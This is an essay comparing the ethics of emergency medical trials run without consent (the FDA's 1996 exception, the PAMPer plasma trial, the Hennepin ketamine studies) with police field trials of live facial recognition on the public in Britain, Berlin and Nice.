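# Testing AI systems on people who cannot consent: lessons from emergency medicine research

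## What it means to be tested without consent

Researchers must normally obtain people's informed consent before experimenting on them. Since 1996, United States rules have allowed a narrow exception, with extra safeguards, for some trials of emergency treatments, because the patients are often unable to consent. Police forces, border agencies and operators of public infrastructure now test artificial intelligence (AI) on people who have not agreed to take part, usually with weaker safeguards or none.

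A typical patient under the medical exception arrives at a trauma centre unconscious, with a severe head injury. The hospital has joined a trial of a drug that can work only if doctors give it soon after the injury. Everyone in the trial gets standard care plus either the drug or a placebo, assigned at random. The patient cannot choose whether to take part. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* points out that a short therapeutic window (the time within which a treatment must start to have a chance of working) also leaves little time to find someone who could choose for them.

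British Transport Police, which polices Britain's railways, chose Victoria station on 11 August 2026 to bring its trial of live facial recognition into the London Underground. Cameras film passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of images of people the force is looking for. The trial began at London Bridge station in February and was due to last six months, with dates and places published in advance, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. In *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*, the force extended the trial to November and said its purpose was to assess how the technology performs in a railway setting. By late September the force had spent about £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests that came directly from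 the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Despite the advance notice, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that travellers had become part of the trial "likely without even realising".

Neither person consented, but the reasons differ. The case for borrowing medicine's safeguards depends a good deal on how much those reasons differ.

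### What consent consists of

The idea of consent entered American law through patients who sued their surgeons for battery, in cases going back to 1905. A court first used "informed consent" as a legal concept in 1957, according to *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form*. The founding text for research is the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trials of Nazi war criminals. It opens by calling the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

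The Belmont Report of 1979, which shaped today's US research rules, came after the scandal of the Tuskegee study. *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh, 2022) recounts how the US Public Health Service offered about 600 African American men treatment for "bad blood", along with meals, medical examinations and burial insurance. The Service was actually observing the effects of untreated syphilis, and it withheld a cure from the men.

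The men in the Tuskegee study had agreed to take part, but nobody had told them what they were agreeing to. A national commission wrote the Belmont Report in response to the study and divided consent into three parts. Information means that the researcher tells people the study's purpose, what will happto them, what the risks are and that they may refuse. Understanding means that they have taken this in. Voluntariness means that they decide free of pressure and face no penalty for refusing.

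The unconscious patient cannot be informed, understand the information, or agree voluntarily, so all three parts of consent are missing. The commuter could do all three, but a notice at a station entrance gives only some of the information, and only to those who read it. Nobody checks what they understood, and whether walking on is voluntary depends on whether there is another way to the train.

### Four reasons for not asking

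Consent can be missing because the person is incapable of deciding, nobody can reach the person or a representative in time, asking would cost too much, or the answer would probably be no.

Many emergency patients fall somewhere between full capacity to consent and none, as Brown, Dickert and Silbergleit (2025) observe in *Exception from Informed Consent in Emergency Care Research*, their introduction to papers from a March 2024 workshop held by the US National Institutes of Health. They describe the consent of someone having a stroke, who may follow only part of an explanation, as partially informed. An ordinary commuter is at the capable end of that range.

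A lack of time excuses emergency researchers from asking for consent only because waiting would harm the patient or make the treatment useless. Police who test an AI system by scanning passing commuters also have only seconds to ask, but a commuter loses nothing if the police ask a day earlier or do not scan at all.

Yeung and Li, in *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025), studied trials of live facial recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice. They accept that London's Metropolitan Police could not feasibly have obtained consent from everyone who walked past its cameras in open public places. The force relied on its common-law powers instead. The obstacle to asking was the size of the crowd. Almost everyone in it could have answered, and some would have refused, especially the people on the watchlist.

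The emergency rule applies only when a patient's condition prevents consent and treatment must start before anyone with legal authority to speak for the patient can give it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, wrote the rule and later a guide to it for review boards, the ethics committees that approve research on people. According to the guide, investigators who have a reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand must ask them for consent then, and must leave out everyone who refused or never decided. Researchers testing an AI system at a commuter station might be able to ask many people in advance, because much of the crowd is the same every weekday.

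Expense and inconvenience do not qualify a trial for the exception. The rule does include a test of whether researchers could "practicably" do the trial with consenting patients alone, but the FDA treats this mainly as a question of whether leaving the others out would bias the result or unduly delay the research. A trial must also meet the rule's other conditions. Linke and colleagues, in *Pain Management Research in Prehospital Settings*, want regulators to extend the exception to conditions that may not threaten life but where asking for consent is impractical, which would be unnecessary if impracticality were already enough. *Conducting Research in Disease Outbreaks* reads the rule the same way for epidemics, where it does not apply either.

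A separate FDA rule, which Brown and colleagues mention, lets review boards waive consent for studies that carry no more than minimal risk. A police force would more naturally rely on this rule, since a scan lasts a moment and leads to nothing for nearly everyone. The argument is weakest for false alerts, where the system mistakes someone for a person on the watchlist and officers can then stop an innocent traveller in public.

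Some people who commented on the FDA's draft rule took it to mean that researchers could skip asking for consent if they expected patients to refuse. The agency replied in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) that it would not consider writing such a rule, and that doing so "would violate ethical principles". The Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to American Indians and Alaska Natives, had pressed this point. It distinguished families whom researchers cannot reach because they have no telephone from families who distrust research and would refuse to take part. Waiving consent because of distrust enrols people against their will, and mostly wrongs the communities where the most people would refuse. This worry applies at least as strongly to policing. Joh writes that American police departments often try out new technology on black, brown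 and low-income communities that they already police heavily. If the police asked for consent, residents of these communities might well refuse.

### Research, practice and deployment

Doctors also try uncertain treatments outside trials, so the Belmont Report distinguishes research from medical practice. The same injection counts as practice if a doctor gives it because it is likely to help the patient, and as research if the doctor gives it as part of a plan meant to produce knowledge that applies to other people.

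US regulations, which Joh quotes, define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge", and they exclude data that agencies collect for criminal investigations. A police trial can fall outside this definition for two reasons. It may aim only to help one force decide about one product, and the data it collects may count as part of a criminal investigation. Europe has had a similar gap, according to Yeung and Li. University teams have to satisfy an ethics committee, while technology tests outside universities have mostly had no systematic oversight.

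For AI, the corresponding line runs between a field test and a deployment. A field test tries out a system in real conditions, on people going about their lives, to find something out. In a deployment, the operator has already decided to use the system and uses it for its intended purpose. Police forces move from one to the other with little formality. In Croydon, south London, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras of a Metropolitan Police pilot. The force announced the results in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* and added that it would keep using static cameras there as part of its regular deployments, so a passer-by would have had trouble telling when the pilot ended.

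Field tests also have consequences of their own. The same force made nine arrests during the ten operational trials it ran between 2016 and 2019, and Yeung and Li doubt that "trial" was the right word for them. A drug company, by contrast, cannot put a new drug on the market until a regulator has approved it based on its trials.

### What a field test can measure

Yeung and Li distinguish functional performance from operational effectiveness. Functional performance is how well the system does its technical task, in this case matching faces correctly. Operational effectiveness is whether it helps the organisation do its job, in this case whether the police find more of the people they are looking for, lawfully and at a sensible cost. Accurate matching does not guarantee operational effectiveness, because after an alert an officer still has to find the person in the crowd, judge whether the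 match is right and have legal grounds for a stop.

The distinction matters for consent because volunteers are enough to measure functional performance. They even give better data. For the first phase of a trial at Berlin's Südkreuz station, the German Federal Police and the rail operator Deutsche Bahn recruited 312 volunteers and gave them transmitters. The testers could therefore tell when a volunteer walked past a camera, and could count the faces that the software missed as well as its false alerts. (The consent was imperfect all the same. Other passengers walked through the same station, and the volunteers did not learn everything that the transmitters recorded.)

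Police running a trial with real suspects cannot count misses this way, because they do not know which wanted people went by unrecognised. In the British rail figures, one false match in half a million faces suggests that the software rarely picks out the wrong traveller. But the lack of arrests could mean either that no wanted person came past or that the cameras failed to recognise those who did. It is impossible to tell which from the figures unless the force also sent people it knew through the crowd.

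However, a force can measure operational effectiveness only on real targets, who do not volunteer. It has to scan a crowd that has not agreed to the test, and tests of this kind most need substitutes for consent.

Both works compare AI tests to research on human subjects. Joh proposes thinking of new automated policing tools as experiments on communities, though she says they are not literally equivalent to medical experiments. She notes that the Los Angeles police already used the word "dosage" for the time officers spent at places picked out by predictive software. Yeung and Li compare facial recognition trials with the phased testing of new drugs. Both comparisons are to ordinary research, in which researchers ask for consent first, whereas the 1996 rule covers research on people who are not asked.

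### How the 1996 exception came about

*Use of deferred consent for severely ill children* notes that before 1996, US regulations had no exception for emergency research above minimal risk. Such research had stalled by the early 1990s, and one commenter on the draft rule dated the halt to mid-1993. Industry met with the FDA in 1993, Congress held a hearing in May 1994, and academic and medical organisations held a conference that October. The FDA published its proposal in September 1995, received about 90 comments, most of them favourable, and issued the final rule on 2 October 1996. The Department of Health and Human Services published matching criteria the same day for research it funds or conducts.

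Sixteen comments opposed the rule. Their writers generally held that nobody should waive informed consent under any circumstances, and some pointed to Nazi Germany or to the American radiation experiments that a presidential committee had recently condemned. The FDA agreed that a waiver is a serious matter. In response, it cited the Belmont Report, which holds that people who cannot decide for themselves are entitled to protection, and that how much protection depends on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. The FDA based the rule on the prospect of direct benefit, the requirement that taking part could help the enrolled person and not only later patients. It also observed that doctors routinely treat people in such emergencies without their consent. That argument has force for a dying patient whose existing treatments are poor, but it has no obvious counterpart when an AI system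 is tested on commuters in a station, who do not need treatment.

Emergency researchers had to seek an exception because the consent rules had stopped their work. The British police forces did not need an exception to run a trial because they had no general duty to obtain consent.

The FDA attached three main safeguards to its exception. Before the trial, investigators or the review board must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which its patients will come. The trial's plans, risks and expected benefits must be made public before it starts, and its results and participants' demographics after it ends. The sponsor must also set up a data monitoring committee, independent of the investigators, which reviews results as they accumulate and can recommend changing or stopping the trial. These safeguards do not replace the entry conditions, which are the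 findings a review board must make before anyone may use the exception.

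## When emergency trials may proceed without consent

Before a trial can use the exception, a review board must record a finding on every entry condition, a doctor with no part in the trial must concur, and the FDA must authorise the trial in writing. Doing well on some conditions cannot make up for failing another, according to the FDA's guide for review boards, *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011). If a board turns down a trial, the sponsor must send the board's reasons to the FDA and to any other board reviewing the same trial or a similar one, which makes it hard to look for a more lenient board. This requirement appears in the text of the rule, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in the online federal code (eCFR).

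The Prehospital Air Medical Plasma trial, or PAMPer, shows how the conditions work in practice. It tested whether air ambulance crews could save badly bleeding patients by giving them plasma, the liquid part of blood, which contains clotting proteins. *Prehospital plasma during air medical transport in trauma patients* (Sperry, Guyette and colleagues, 2018) reports the results. The trial ran from May 2014 to October 2017, with crews from 27 air bases flying patients to nine trauma centres. Patients qualified if their systolic blood pressure fell below 70, or below 90 with a heart rate above 108.

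A computer assigned each base to plasma or to standard care, one month at a time. The researchers randomised bases instead of individual patients because thawed plasma was scarce and keeps for only five days. In plasma months the crew gave two units before any other fluid. In the other months patients got standard care, which was mainly a salt solution. Crews at 13 of the bases also carried red blood cells in both kinds of month.

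### A deadly condition and poor treatment

The patients must be in a life-threatening situation, but death need not be imminent. The FDA counts any condition in which death is likely unless something interrupts its course. It includes stroke and severe head injury because, during the hours when a treatment might work, nobody can tell who will survive. Several commenters on the draft rule wanted it to cover permanent disability as well, but the agency answered that Congress had limited the exception to threats to life. A trial may still measure disability instead of deaths if the two are closely linked. The requirement rules out research on someone who has been in a coma for months, since the researchers can wait for a representative to decide. PAMPer's patients easily met the requirement, as about 30% died within a month.

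Available treatments must also be unproven or unsatisfactory. The FDA considers a treatment unproven if no substantial evidence shows that it is effective, which is true of much standard emergency care. An unsatisfactory treatment works but has serious drawbacks. For example, too many patients may die despite it, or it may act too slowly or need refrigeration that an ambulance lacks. A company could not use the exception merely to test a rival to a treatment that already works well and safely. In PAMPer's case, many bleeding patients were still dying despite standard care, and no large trial had established whether plasma given in flight would help or harm them.

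Finally, the trial must be both necessary and able to show whether the new treatment is safe and effective. In the FDA's view, a board should reject a badly designed trial even if the treatment looks promising, because doctors would learn nothing from using people who had not agreed to take part.

### Nobody to ask

An emergency trial may proceed without consent only if the patient's condition prevents them from consenting, there is too little time to reach a legally authorised representative, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand.

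Researchers must therefore ask any patient who is awake and able to weigh the decision. The FDA says that patients who are conscious but too ill to take in a full explanation can still refuse. If a treatment can wait an hour for a spouse to arrive, the researchers have to wait. If a planned operation carries a known risk of stroke, they have to ask patients for consent before surgery. Asking in advance is unrealistic when the emergency is rare even among people at risk. A dangerous heart rhythm may affect only a tiny fraction of the cardiac patients entering a hospital, and a trial that relied on advance consent from all of them might take far too long.

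Half of PAMPer's patients had a breathing tube before they reached the trauma centre, and nearly half scored below 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which indicates deep unconsciousness. The journey took about 40 minutes. Most had been hurt in road accidents or other events that nobody could have predicted. The 111 patients whom crews collected from another hospital's emergency department fit the conditions for proceeding without consent less well. Their journeys were somewhat longer, and hospital staff may have had a better chance of reaching a relative.

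The fourth condition, that the trial could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, applies to the trial as a whole. If some stroke patients can consent and others are comatose, researchers must study only those who can consent, provided the results would also hold for the comatose patients. Often they would not, because sicker patients may respond differently or be more vulnerable to side effects. If PAMPer had enrolled only patients alert enough to consent, it would have missed many of the people most likely to die.

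Investigators must then define the therapeutic window from scientific evidence and commit to trying to reach each patient's representative within it. If they reach the representative, they must ask for consent. The FDA does not expect them to spend the whole window searching, since most emergency treatments work less well when delayed. The review board decides how many minutes the search should take, and the investigators later report their efforts to the board.

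The board must also approve a consent form for use whenever someone can be asked, and a procedure for letting relatives object. Even a relative with no legal authority to consent can keep the patient out of the trial by objecting. PAMPer's crews excluded anyone who objected at the scene, anyone whose family objected, and anyone wearing the trial's opt-out bracelet. The exception applies patient by patient, and only when the attempt to ask has failed or could not be made.

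### A prospect of benefit

The trial must offer each participant a prospect of direct benefit. The board has to find that the patient's situation calls for intervention, that animal and other preclinical studies suggest the treatment could help, and that the risks are reasonable given the condition and what standard treatment offers. The FDA expects researchers to do the earliest drug studies, which measure how a drug moves through the body, in people who can consent, because these studies rarely benefit participants. For the same reason, researchers could not use the exception to take extra blood samples from unconscious patients just to learn more about shock.

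Under the draft rule, a review board had to judge whether a trial was "in the interests of the subjects". Commenters pointed out that a board cannot know the interests of an unconscious stranger, and the FDA dropped the phrase. Under the final wording, the board must judge the treatment, which it can do from evidence. There was such evidence for PAMPer. Earlier trials had found that plasma helped bleeding patients after they reached hospital, and there was reason to think that giving it sooner would help more.

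Patients in the comparison group do not receive the promising treatment, but they usually still get standard care, so the FDA reasoned that they are no worse off than if the trial had never taken place. When the new treatment replaces standard care, the FDA suggests that review boards look harder at why standard care is inadequate and perhaps ask for more evidence.

### What PAMPer found

Thirty days after enrolment, 23.2% of the 230 patients in the plasma group had died, compared with 33.0% of the 271 in the standard-care group. That is a difference of 9.8 percentage points, or roughly one fewer death for every ten patients treated. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 18.6 points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Five patients given plasma had minor reactions possibly related to it, compared with one in the other group.

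The crews and the hospital doctors knew who had received plasma, which could have influenced their treatment. The standard-care patients also received more salt solution on the way to the hospital, and 42% of them received red cells, compared with 26% of the plasma patients. When Sperry and colleagues adjusted for both differences, the odds of death were still 39% lower with plasma.

A second trial, COMBAT, gave plasma to patients travelling by road, usually on short journeys, and found no reduction in deaths. *Pre-hospital plasma in haemorrhagic shock management* pooled the two trials and found fewer deaths in the first 24 hours but no significant difference after a month. *The Pathophysiology and Management of Hemorrhagic Shock in the Polytrauma Patient* describes another combined analysis, which found a benefit at 28 days when the journey took longer than 20 minutes. Researchers made that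 comparison after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, journey length could plausibly explain why the two trials had different results. Without randomised trials, doctors could hardly have worked this out from their experience with plasma in hospitals.

### The moral case and its critics

The argument for the exception has five premises:

1. Existing treatment for these patients is poor.
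2. Only trials can reliably show whether something else is better.
3. Nobody can be asked in time.
4. The trial may help the person enrolled.
5. If regulators banned such trials, doctors would go on giving these patients care that nobody had properly tested.

It follows, on this view, that a well-protected trial treats the patients better than a ban would. Critics have attacked every premise.

Whether existing treatment is poor enough depends on how one reads "unsatisfactory", which can be read broadly. Some people who commented on the draft rule warned that researchers would abuse the exception without a clear definition. The FDA's later guide did not narrow the term much. A treatment can count as unsatisfactory because it is only partly effective, and a drug can count as unproven because its label does not cover the use in question. One commenter proposed an older, stricter test, which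 would allow a trial only if no approved or generally recognised therapy offered an equal or better chance of saving the patient's life. The FDA declined, and replied that boards and its own staff would examine each trial and that public scrutiny would expose abuses. This answer is fair only if the reviewers are independent and willing to refuse trials, because the wording alone would allow a wide range of them.

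A commenter suggested comparing new patients with the records of earlier ones, so that no one would be assigned to a treatment at random. The FDA replied that such comparisons cannot reliably detect small but worthwhile benefits and often suggest benefits that do not exist. Medical history also supports the FDA's position, since controlled trials have shown that some standard emergency treatments, which doctors had adopted in good faith, were useless or even harmful. Critics have a stronger case when they ask researchers to try a treatment first in people who can consent, and the practicability condition already requires this where the results would apply to patients who cannot.

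Usually nobody at the bedside can be asked for consent, but that does not show what the patient would have said. Presumed consent is a prediction rather than actual consent. Defenders of emergency research often add that most people would choose the chance of a better treatment, but the prediction will be wrong for some people. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports later interviews with 93 patients and relatives from the PAMPer trial. Of these, 88% accepted enrolment without consent in their own case, but about 9% said they would have opted out if they had known how.

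The FDA based the rule on the duty to protect people who cannot decide and on the prospect of benefit to them, not on presumed consent. This is more honest than pretending the patient agreed, but it means accepting the critics' main point that some people will end up in trials they would have refused. The FDA also encouraged researchers to offer opt-out bracelets and to respect refusals recorded in advance, but no procedure can identify all of these people in time.

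Critics objected more sharply to the promise of benefit. A trial is ethical only if experts are uncertain whether the new treatment is better, a state known as clinical equipoise, so critics asked how anyone could say that taking part is good for the patient. The FDA answered that researchers can reasonably hope for a benefit, and even expect one, while knowing that such hopes are often disappointed. It asked for more evidence than usual in these trials so that researchers could honestly describe the treatment as promising for the patient. Such a hope can justify offering a treatment, but the treated group may not do better, and in some trials it will do worse.

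Critics can accept that untested care is bad and still see a difference between a doctor choosing a treatment for a particular patient, even by guesswork, and a trial assigning one at random. The reply again depends on equipoise. The FDA considered it enough that a reasonable minority of doctors believed the new treatment was at least as good as the old one. Random assignment then does not deprive anyone of care that is known to be better. The reply fails if one treatment is clearly riskier for a particular patient and the trial stops the doctor from avoiding it.

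One commenter questioned why, if a trial is good for patients, researchers should leave out people who cannot consent whenever they can find enough people who can. Leaving them out would seem to deny them the benefit. The FDA replied that nobody has a right to a place in a trial, and that research on people who cannot decide should be a last resort. It compared the rule with the practice of testing treatments on adults before young children. This matters for any attempt to extend the exception to other fields, because it means that a prospect of benefit is not enough. Researchers must also have no reasonable way to learn the same thing from people who consent.

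### Deferred consent in Britain and the European Union

British and EU law deal with the same problem through deferred consent, in which doctors enrol the patient first and ask for consent as soon as they can. Britain has allowed this in emergency drug trials since 2006 for adults and 2008 for children, if an ethics committee approves. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 is broader than the American rule because it covers any sudden serious condition, but it is stricter about risk because the trial may add only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. Neither British nor EU law requires community consultation.

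The FDA had considered and rejected deferred consent, although an industry association told the agency that American researchers had used it successfully from about 1980 to 1993. A patient or relative who is asked afterwards can no longer prevent the treatment, so in the agency's view their agreement is not genuine consent. The objection is sound for the first dose, but patients or their representatives can still consent to later treatment and follow-up, and PAMPer's researchers asked them to do so.

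The systems also differ on what happens to the data when someone refuses or withdraws consent. EU law lets the person object to the use of data already collected. The FDA said in 1996 that people who leave a trial cannot withdraw such data, because it needs complete results to judge a product. PAMPer, however, excluded from its analysis 20 patients who had withdrawn or not given consent, as the terms of its approval required.

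### The Hennepin ketamine studies

The entry conditions protect people only if researchers apply for the exception. At Hennepin County Medical Center in Minneapolis, researchers tested sedatives on severely agitated people without consent and without using the exception. The hospital's review board had waived consent after deciding that the studies involved no more than minimal risk, according to a letter from the advocacy group Public Citizen asking the FDA and OHRP to investigate. The general federal rules for research allow such a waiver without the exception's entry conditions or added safeguards.

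The first study compared ketamine, a powerful anaesthetic, with haloperidol, an older sedative. Paramedics gave one drug for about six months and then switched to the other, so the drug a patient received depended on the date. The ketamine group calmed down faster, in 5 minutes compared with 17. But doctors had to put breathing tubes into 25 of the 64 people given ketamine (39%), compared with 3 of the 82 given haloperidol (4%). Because the groups came from different periods, the comparison is less reliable than if patients had been assigned at random. Even so, these figures make it very hard to describe the study as minimal risk.

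Jon Cole, the lead researcher, applied to the FDA for permission in May 2014. On a call that June, the agency's staff told him his plan had no reliable way to exclude pregnant women or children. They also warned him about giving ketamine to intoxicated people and asked how paramedics would deal with breathing problems. Cole withdrew the application and ran a very similar study without one, as the agency recounted in its warning letter, *Jon B. Cole, MD* (2021). That study enrolled a pregnant woman, and a second one, comparing ketamine with midazolam, enrolled two children.

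The FDA rejected Cole's defence that the drugs were ordinary treatments and that paramedics remained free to choose among them. During the ketamine phase of the first study, the ambulance service had taken haloperidol off its vehicles. When paramedics asked for it back to treat agitated patients who could not be in the study, the service's medical director refused because it would "dilute the number of potential subjects" in the ketamine group. The agency held that an investigator who limits treatment choices in this way is conducting research. The Belmont Report draws the same distinction between research and practice, which the researchers had tried to blur.

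The second study stopped in June 2018 after the local *Star Tribune* reported that police had encouraged medical staff to sedate people, including some who were already handcuffed and strapped to stretchers. According to *The Hospitalist*, the hospital asked for a review of cases involving its paramedics, and Sally Yates, a former US deputy attorney general, led an independent investigation into whether police had urged paramedics to use ketamine. The hospital's chief medical officer, William Heegaard, told Hennepin County commissioners on 26 June that nothing unusual was happening in its research, the *Star Tribune* reported.

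FDA inspectors who visited in August 2018 disagreed. They found that the board had waived consent for four trials without determining that any of them met the criteria for the emergency exception, according to RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation. The board had also sent at least five studies through a fast-track review that they did not qualify for. In one of the four trials, the sedative that emergency department patients received depended on when they arrived. The researchers had described this trial as observational. A critic quoted in KQED's *ER patients given ketamine, other drugs in clinical trials without their consent* called that an "end-run" around the FDA, which had not cleared the researchers' original plan.

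The ketamine studies probably could not have met the entry conditions. Severe agitation can be dangerous, but the board never found that these patients were likely to die without intervention, and paramedics already had other sedatives to give them. If the researchers had applied for the exception, they would at least have had to defend their answers on both points to the FDA. They would also have had to consult the community beforehand, and residents could have raised the question of police involvement.

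The FDA sent warning letters to Cole and a colleague, mainly for running the trials without the required drug applications. In November 2021, after the letters were sent, Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to begin proceedings to disqualify the researchers, and said the agency should have made the hospital contact more than 1,700 people enrolled without consent. The FDA rejected the petition. The hospital told The Hospitalist that the decision validated the changes it had made to its research programme since 2018, while Michael Carome of Public Citizen called the agency's response a "slap-on-the-wrist" that could embolden others.

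## Police trials of live facial recognition

The Hennepin researchers bypassed rules that applied to them, but few such rules applied to the British police forces that began testing live facial recognition in 2016. No review board had to approve their trials, and the forces decided for themselves where to put the cameras, whom to look for and how long to continue. Police in Berlin and Nice used volunteers, which solved part of the consent problem but limited what they could find out.

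### How the software finds a match

The software finds each face in the video and converts its measurements into a template, a numerical description. It compares this template with those of everyone on the watchlist and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score reaches a threshold the police have set, officers receive an alert. They decide whether the match looks right and whether to stop the person.

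A lower threshold finds more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software at several thresholds. At the default of 0.6, with a watchlist as long as the force's, the results suggested about one false alert for every 6,000 faces. There were none at 0.64 and more at 0.58 and 0.56, where the software also wrongly matched black people more often than others, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, since every extra face on it is another chance of a mistake. Yeung and Li give the NPL's figure as one in 6,000 for a list of 10,000 images and one in 60,000 for a list of 1,000.

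Even at these error rates, many alerts can be false, because few people in a crowd are on the watchlist. If 60,000 people pass the cameras and the system wrongly flags one in 6,000, officers will get about ten false alerts. If only five people on the watchlist walk past, at least two-thirds of the alerts will be false.

### Ten trials in London

The Metropolitan Police ran ten operational trials between August 2016 and February 2019, looking for real targets. From the fifth trial onwards, a researcher from the University of Essex observed the officers. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) lists the alerts and the length of the watchlist for all ten trials.

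| Trial | Faces on watchlist | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2016 | 266 | 1 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, August 2017 | 528 | 96 |
| Remembrance Sunday, November 2017 | 42 | 7 |
| Port of Hull, June 2018 | 144 | 0 |
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 |
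| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 |

Published accounts of how well the system worked differ, mainly because they count different things. Fussey and Murray analysed only the last six trials, which produced 46 alerts. They left out three that came before officers were in position to respond, and counted two matches of the same person as one. Of the remaining 42, officers dismissed 16 as unconvincing. They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four, usually in the crowd. They checked the identity of the remaining 22 and found that the system had matched 14 incorrectly and eight correctly.

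Yeung and Li report about 18,260 faces scanned, 27 approaches by officers, ten correct matches and nine arrests across all ten trials. That is five more approaches and two more correct matches than Fussey and Murray counted. The four earlier trials and the repeated match could account for the difference.

The same system can look accurate or inaccurate depending on whether its false alerts are counted as a share of faces scanned or of all alerts. The first measures a passer-by's risk of being wrongly flagged, and the second measures how far an officer can trust an alert. Even if 140 of the 150 alerts were false, the system wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the faces it scanned. Yet only eight of Fussey and Murray's 42 alerts, or 19%, were verifiably correct, though the true share may be higher because nobody checked the people whom officers dismissed or lost. Campaigners prefer to count by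 alerts. Big Brother Watch put the force's false matches at 150 out of 175 in an early tally.

It is harder to say whether the trials helped the police do their job. Yeung and Li report that the NPL, in an evaluation the force commissioned, concluded that the technology was a valuable tool and attributed most of the arrests to longer watchlists. Fussey and Murray saw no direct relationship between the length of the watchlist and the number of alerts. The first trials in Stratford and Soho produced five alerts each, although the Soho list was more than four times as long. The force also changed its matching software after the third trial, and the sites, crowds and hours varied, so nobody can isolate the effect of the watchlist.

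Some sites did not suit the force's aims either. The force put cameras at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford partly to reduce crime, though its own intelligence showed that most of the offences happened some distance away. Senior local officers linked much of that crime to homeless people, few of whom went into the centre.

### What Londoners could refuse

Nobody asked passers-by for consent. According to Parikiaki's *London Policing Ethics Panel final report on the Met's trial* (2019), the force said it had used the cameras openly, handing out leaflets and putting up posters while officers explained the technology. Fussey and Murray found that the notices gave the time and place of the test but were less clear about its purpose and whom the police were looking for. The force began publishing information about the trials on its website only in July 2018, when half of them were over.

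People could not avoid the cameras in the earliest trials. That changed after the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, and campaign groups insisted on a way around them. Even then, avoiding the cameras could mean crossing the street or walking for an extra 18 minutes. Some officers regarded people who turned away as suspicious, though officers had been told at briefings in Stratford that this was not suspicious in itself. At Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face.

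Fussey and Murray attribute this problem to mixing research with police work. A researcher would see someone who walks away from the cameras as declining to take part, but a police officer may think that person has something to hide. In the PAMPer plasma trial, by contrast, an objection simply kept the patient out of the study.

False alerts did the most obvious harm. In one incident, five plain-clothes officers took a 14-year-old black schoolboy into a side street, holding him by the wrists, before discovering that the match was wrong. The force relied on officers to catch such mistakes, but Fussey and Murray noticed that officers tended to intervene. During the second Romford trial, officers on the street received alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled colleagues in the control room who had decided against a stop, but never overruled a decision to make one.

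Hardly anyone outside the force could have halted the trials. Its website named three regulators that supposedly monitored its use of the technology, but the office of one, the Biometrics Commissioner, told the Essex researchers that this was not part of its job. MayorWatch's *Met urged to set out legal basis for facial recognition technology* reports that the London Policing Ethics Panel, an independent body, called on the force to publish its view of the legal basis before holding any more trials. The ten operational trials were over by the time the panel published its final report in May 2019. According to the Greater London Authority's *Independent panel delivers report*, the force replied that it had already adopted some of the recommendations and would adopt the rest by the end of July, and acknowledged that no specific legal framework existed.

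The force deserves credit for opening its trials to scrutiny. It gave the Essex researchers, who were funded by a public research council, access to its control rooms, planning meetings and documents. It also announced most of the later trials several days ahead, knowing that this would give opponents time to organise. None of this obliged it to act on the researchers' findings. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, but the force adopted the technology permanently six months after their report appeared.

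### South Wales and the Bridges ruling

South Wales Police held 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020, at football matches, concerts, royal visits and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The force, too, relied on its common-law powers instead of asking for consent. The Home Office, the interior ministry, paid for most of the programme on condition that it was independently evaluated, so the force commissioned an evaluation from Cardiff University.

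The force had set no clearer purpose than testing the technology's "overall utility", which left little to measure the results against. The evaluators could not quantify any effect on crime, but they found that poor watchlist pictures, some copied from social media, worsened the system's performance. They ran a separate controlled test of image quality, and the police changed their watchlists in response. This is how a trial should work, though it would have been better to test the pictures before using them to search a crowd.

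Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner, sued over the programme with the support of the human rights group Liberty, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in 2020. The court accepted that the police's common-law powers were a sufficient basis for using the cameras, but found that the force's policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use them and whom to look for. One watchlist category, people "where intelligence is required", could include almost anybody.

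The court also faulted the force for wrongly concluding, in its data protection impact assessment, that the trials did not interfere with privacy. The law requires this assessment to study the risks to people's rights. The court further criticized the force for accepting without evidence the software company's assurance that the training data were diverse enough, since British public bodies have a legal duty to consider whether their actions might discriminate. The company would not let the police see the data.

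A competent review board would probably have raised all of these objections before the first trial, whereas a court could raise them only after somebody had sued. Bridges was not on a watchlist, so the judges did not decide whether the police may search crowds using custody photographs of people who have not been convicted. Lawyers and ministers still disagree about whether the court approved live facial recognition in general.

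### Volunteers in Berlin and Nice

The Berlin trial at Südkreuz station ran from August 2017 to July 2018, with 312 volunteers in its first phase and 201 in its second. Each received a €25 gift card, and a few who passed through most often won Apple watches. Germany's data protection commissioner had approved the trial on condition that the participants consented voluntarily, whereas no outside official had a say over the London trials.

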